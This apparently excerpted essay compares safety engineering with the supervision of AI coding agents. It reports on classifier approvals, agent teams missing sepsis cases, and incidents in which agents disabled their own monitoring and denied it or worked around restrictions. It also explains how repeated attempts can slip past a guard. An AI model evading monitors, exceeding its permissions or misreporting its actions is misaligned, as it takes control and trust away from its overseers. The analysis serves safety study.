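Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product. In the new "auto mode", a classifier checks each command in place of the user and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

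| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 remaining dangerous ones. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the classifier's. The dangerous commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, which is a mild case of common-cause failure.

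A classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, so a full comparison also needs the number of harmless commands blocked. At one company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked command.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves and may keep manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the experiment suggests doing so early in a session.

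Experience seems to change how people supervise an agent as well as how much. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% versus about 5%. If they had simply become complacent, we would expect fewer interruptions. Some users may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible use of limited attention.

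### When nobody in a team of agents checks the whole

Companies also combine agents into teams, in which one agent divides up the work and others do the parts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

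The researchers made these goals incompatible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss half of the sepsis cases even if every patient it treated had sepsis. The agents had to choose between keeping to the budget and treating more of the sepsis cases, and according to the task description, a missed case was fatal.

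Each team had a manager and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's results on one task, or when it works alone, are a poor guide to how a team of its copies will do on another task.

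Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present. Each coder mostly kept to its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, discover that it missed patients, or try to repair it once they knew. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

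That calculation can't prove the cause, since something else could make a run both more thorough and more cautious. But the researchers also changed the teams. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to edit any part of it, raised the score by 26 points. Doing this and also having the manager write a safety specification raised it by 32. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

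The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model judged the agents' actions.

This is a system failure in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. It resembles Uber's test division, which had no safety department before the Tempe crash, more than it resembles a failed autopilot. The remedy is also one that safety engineers have long used, which is to write safety requirements and make somebody responsible for the complete system. The result therefore supports the practice claim, although it comes from a type of component that no existing standard was written to cover.

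### Where the comparison is weakest

Critics of the comparison can point out, as Wang and colleagues do, that work on supervisory control mostly studied trained operators of automation with a fixed function, while agents take open-ended requests from ordinary users. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, likewise note that engineers design many critical systems for trained operators, not the untrained public.

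The difference in training matters less than it seems to, because evidence from ordinary drivers, who get no training in driver assistance, also supports the interaction claim. The open-ended requests are a bigger problem for the comparison. An analyst can go through the four ways in which SMIRK's command to brake could be unsafe, but there is no comparable list for an agent that can run any command on a computer. The same command may also be harmless on one machine and disastrous on another.

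The most serious difference is that agents have acted against restrictions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during coding tasks, and one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when it should not have, including some US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

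How much these cases count against the comparison depends on why they happened. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether its agents followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Following instructions too zealously resembles older failures, because a conventional program can also do exactly what someone asked and cause unintended harm. A tendency to evade monitoring has no equivalent in an autopilot, which may behave unexpectedly but doesn't look for another way to reach its target altitude after the pilot has blocked the first.

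An earlier set of incidents shows how the two kinds of cause can combine. During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models attacked real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. That much is an ordinary system failure, in which a component acted on false information. But Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, but added that the models never departed from the exercise they had been given and in some cases tried to stop.

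The most worrying possibility is that a model acts on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. Anthropic calls this "agentic misalignment". Safety engineers don't usually ask whether a component such as a valve has a motive, and they can leave that question open for a model too, but they can't assume that its failures are random with respect to the safeguards.

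METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an AI evaluation organisation, scores each case for overreach and for deception. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is less reassuring given OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had weakened the monitoring, whatever the reason.

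### Engineer safe use, or align the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that developers should stop trying to make AI safe and concentrate on using it safely. They consider aligning an opaque model an intractable problem, and in their 2024 paper they say that adjusting a model to reduce its own risks is like having a fox guard the henhouse. As with learned perception, they would analyse the hazards of each application and put external monitors, partitions and fail-safe mechanisms around the model.

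The incidents above give this view some support. Narrower access would have limited the damage from Replit's agent and from Kiro, even with the same models. The sepsis experiment also shows that a team of agents can behave badly even when each agent runs on a model its developer has already aligned.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their method gets harder to apply as AI does more of the work. They describe a range from systems that use AI only for perception to general language models that can do almost any task at a computer. For the general models, it is hard to specify what a correct result is, and checking a result will often require more AI. Their 2024 paper adds that accidents in modern aircraft come from mistakes about requirements and hazards, not from failures to verify that the software meets its requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the environment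 it will operate in, so the most error-prone work, identifying requirements and hazards, falls to whoever builds an application on it. Some of these people, such as a founder using a coding agent, are unlikely to do a hazard analysis.

Alignment researchers answer that external checks weaken as systems grow more capable. One check is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI evaluated its Astra model and found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would have become less useful even though nobody had changed the monitor.

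Persistence also weakens a check. Suppose a guard misses 5% of unsafe actions, and an agent responds to each block by trying a different unsafe action. If the guard's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^*k*:

| Attempts | Chance that one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

An agent can respond to a block by looking for an action its guard will miss, whereas a braking system doesn't look for images on which its guard will fail. In practice, the agent's next attempt is often safe, and designers can limit the number of attempts. Auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Alignment helps in a way the guard can't, because a model that stops after the first block, or never attempts the action, gives the guard far fewer chances to fail.

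External checks may still be useful despite this reply, since a better model can also make a better checker. Auto mode's classifier was as effective late in a session as at the start, unlike the human testers. Removing an agent's access to a database also works however capable the agent is, as long as it can't regain access another way. The two sides disagree most about tasks where the agent needs the same access that makes it dangerous.

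People in many jobs also need dangerous access, so an employee may be a better comparison than an autopilot for tasks that require it. Companies already use restricted access, logs and second signatures to limit what employees can do, and none of these requires knowing an employee's motives.

The comparison with an employee fits Kiro well, because a rule about who may approve changes failed. It fits less well in other respects, since an employee may fear dismissal, and two employees who must both sign usually have different blind spots. Two copies of one model probably share theirs, so a second copy's approval is a weaker check than approval from a second person who reads the request carefully.

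The protection that external checks must provide depends on how capable AI becomes, and how soon. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby called the threats from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks) "remote", because current technology was a long way from real intelligence. They wanted policy to focus on harms from systems only a little more powerful than those that existed then.

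The case for giving up on alignment depends on that judgment being right, though the case for external checks does not. If much more capable systems arrive soon and alignment has been abandoned, the checks will have to contain them without any help from the models' own behavior.

### Safety cases at AI developers

At least one AI developer has written a document much like a safety case. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Its evidence included automated audits of the models' behaviour and an evaluation by Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation.

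A safety case can use arguments from both sides of the alignment dispute. Suppose a company wants to argue that its coding agent won't destroy customer data. It could claim that the agent can't, because the agent has no access to the live database or to the backups, which are kept on a separate system. Engineers can check this with conventional methods. Or the company could claim that the agent has access but won't misuse it, which requires evidence about the model's behaviour in situations that testers may not have thought of. By the 3/*n* rule, even 3,000 tasks without a destructive action would support only a rate below one in 1,000, and only for tasks like those in the test. The first claim is much easier to defend, but if the agent's job is to repair the live database, the company has to defend the second.

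The value of a safety case also depends on who examines it. An aircraft maker must persuade a regulator that can refuse to let the aircraft fly. In September 2026, OpenAI was developing a voluntary framework for reporting cases of misalignment. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover the company's recent incidents, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. If a developer writes the safety case, judges it and decides whether to release the model, nobody outside the company has the power to reject a weak argument.
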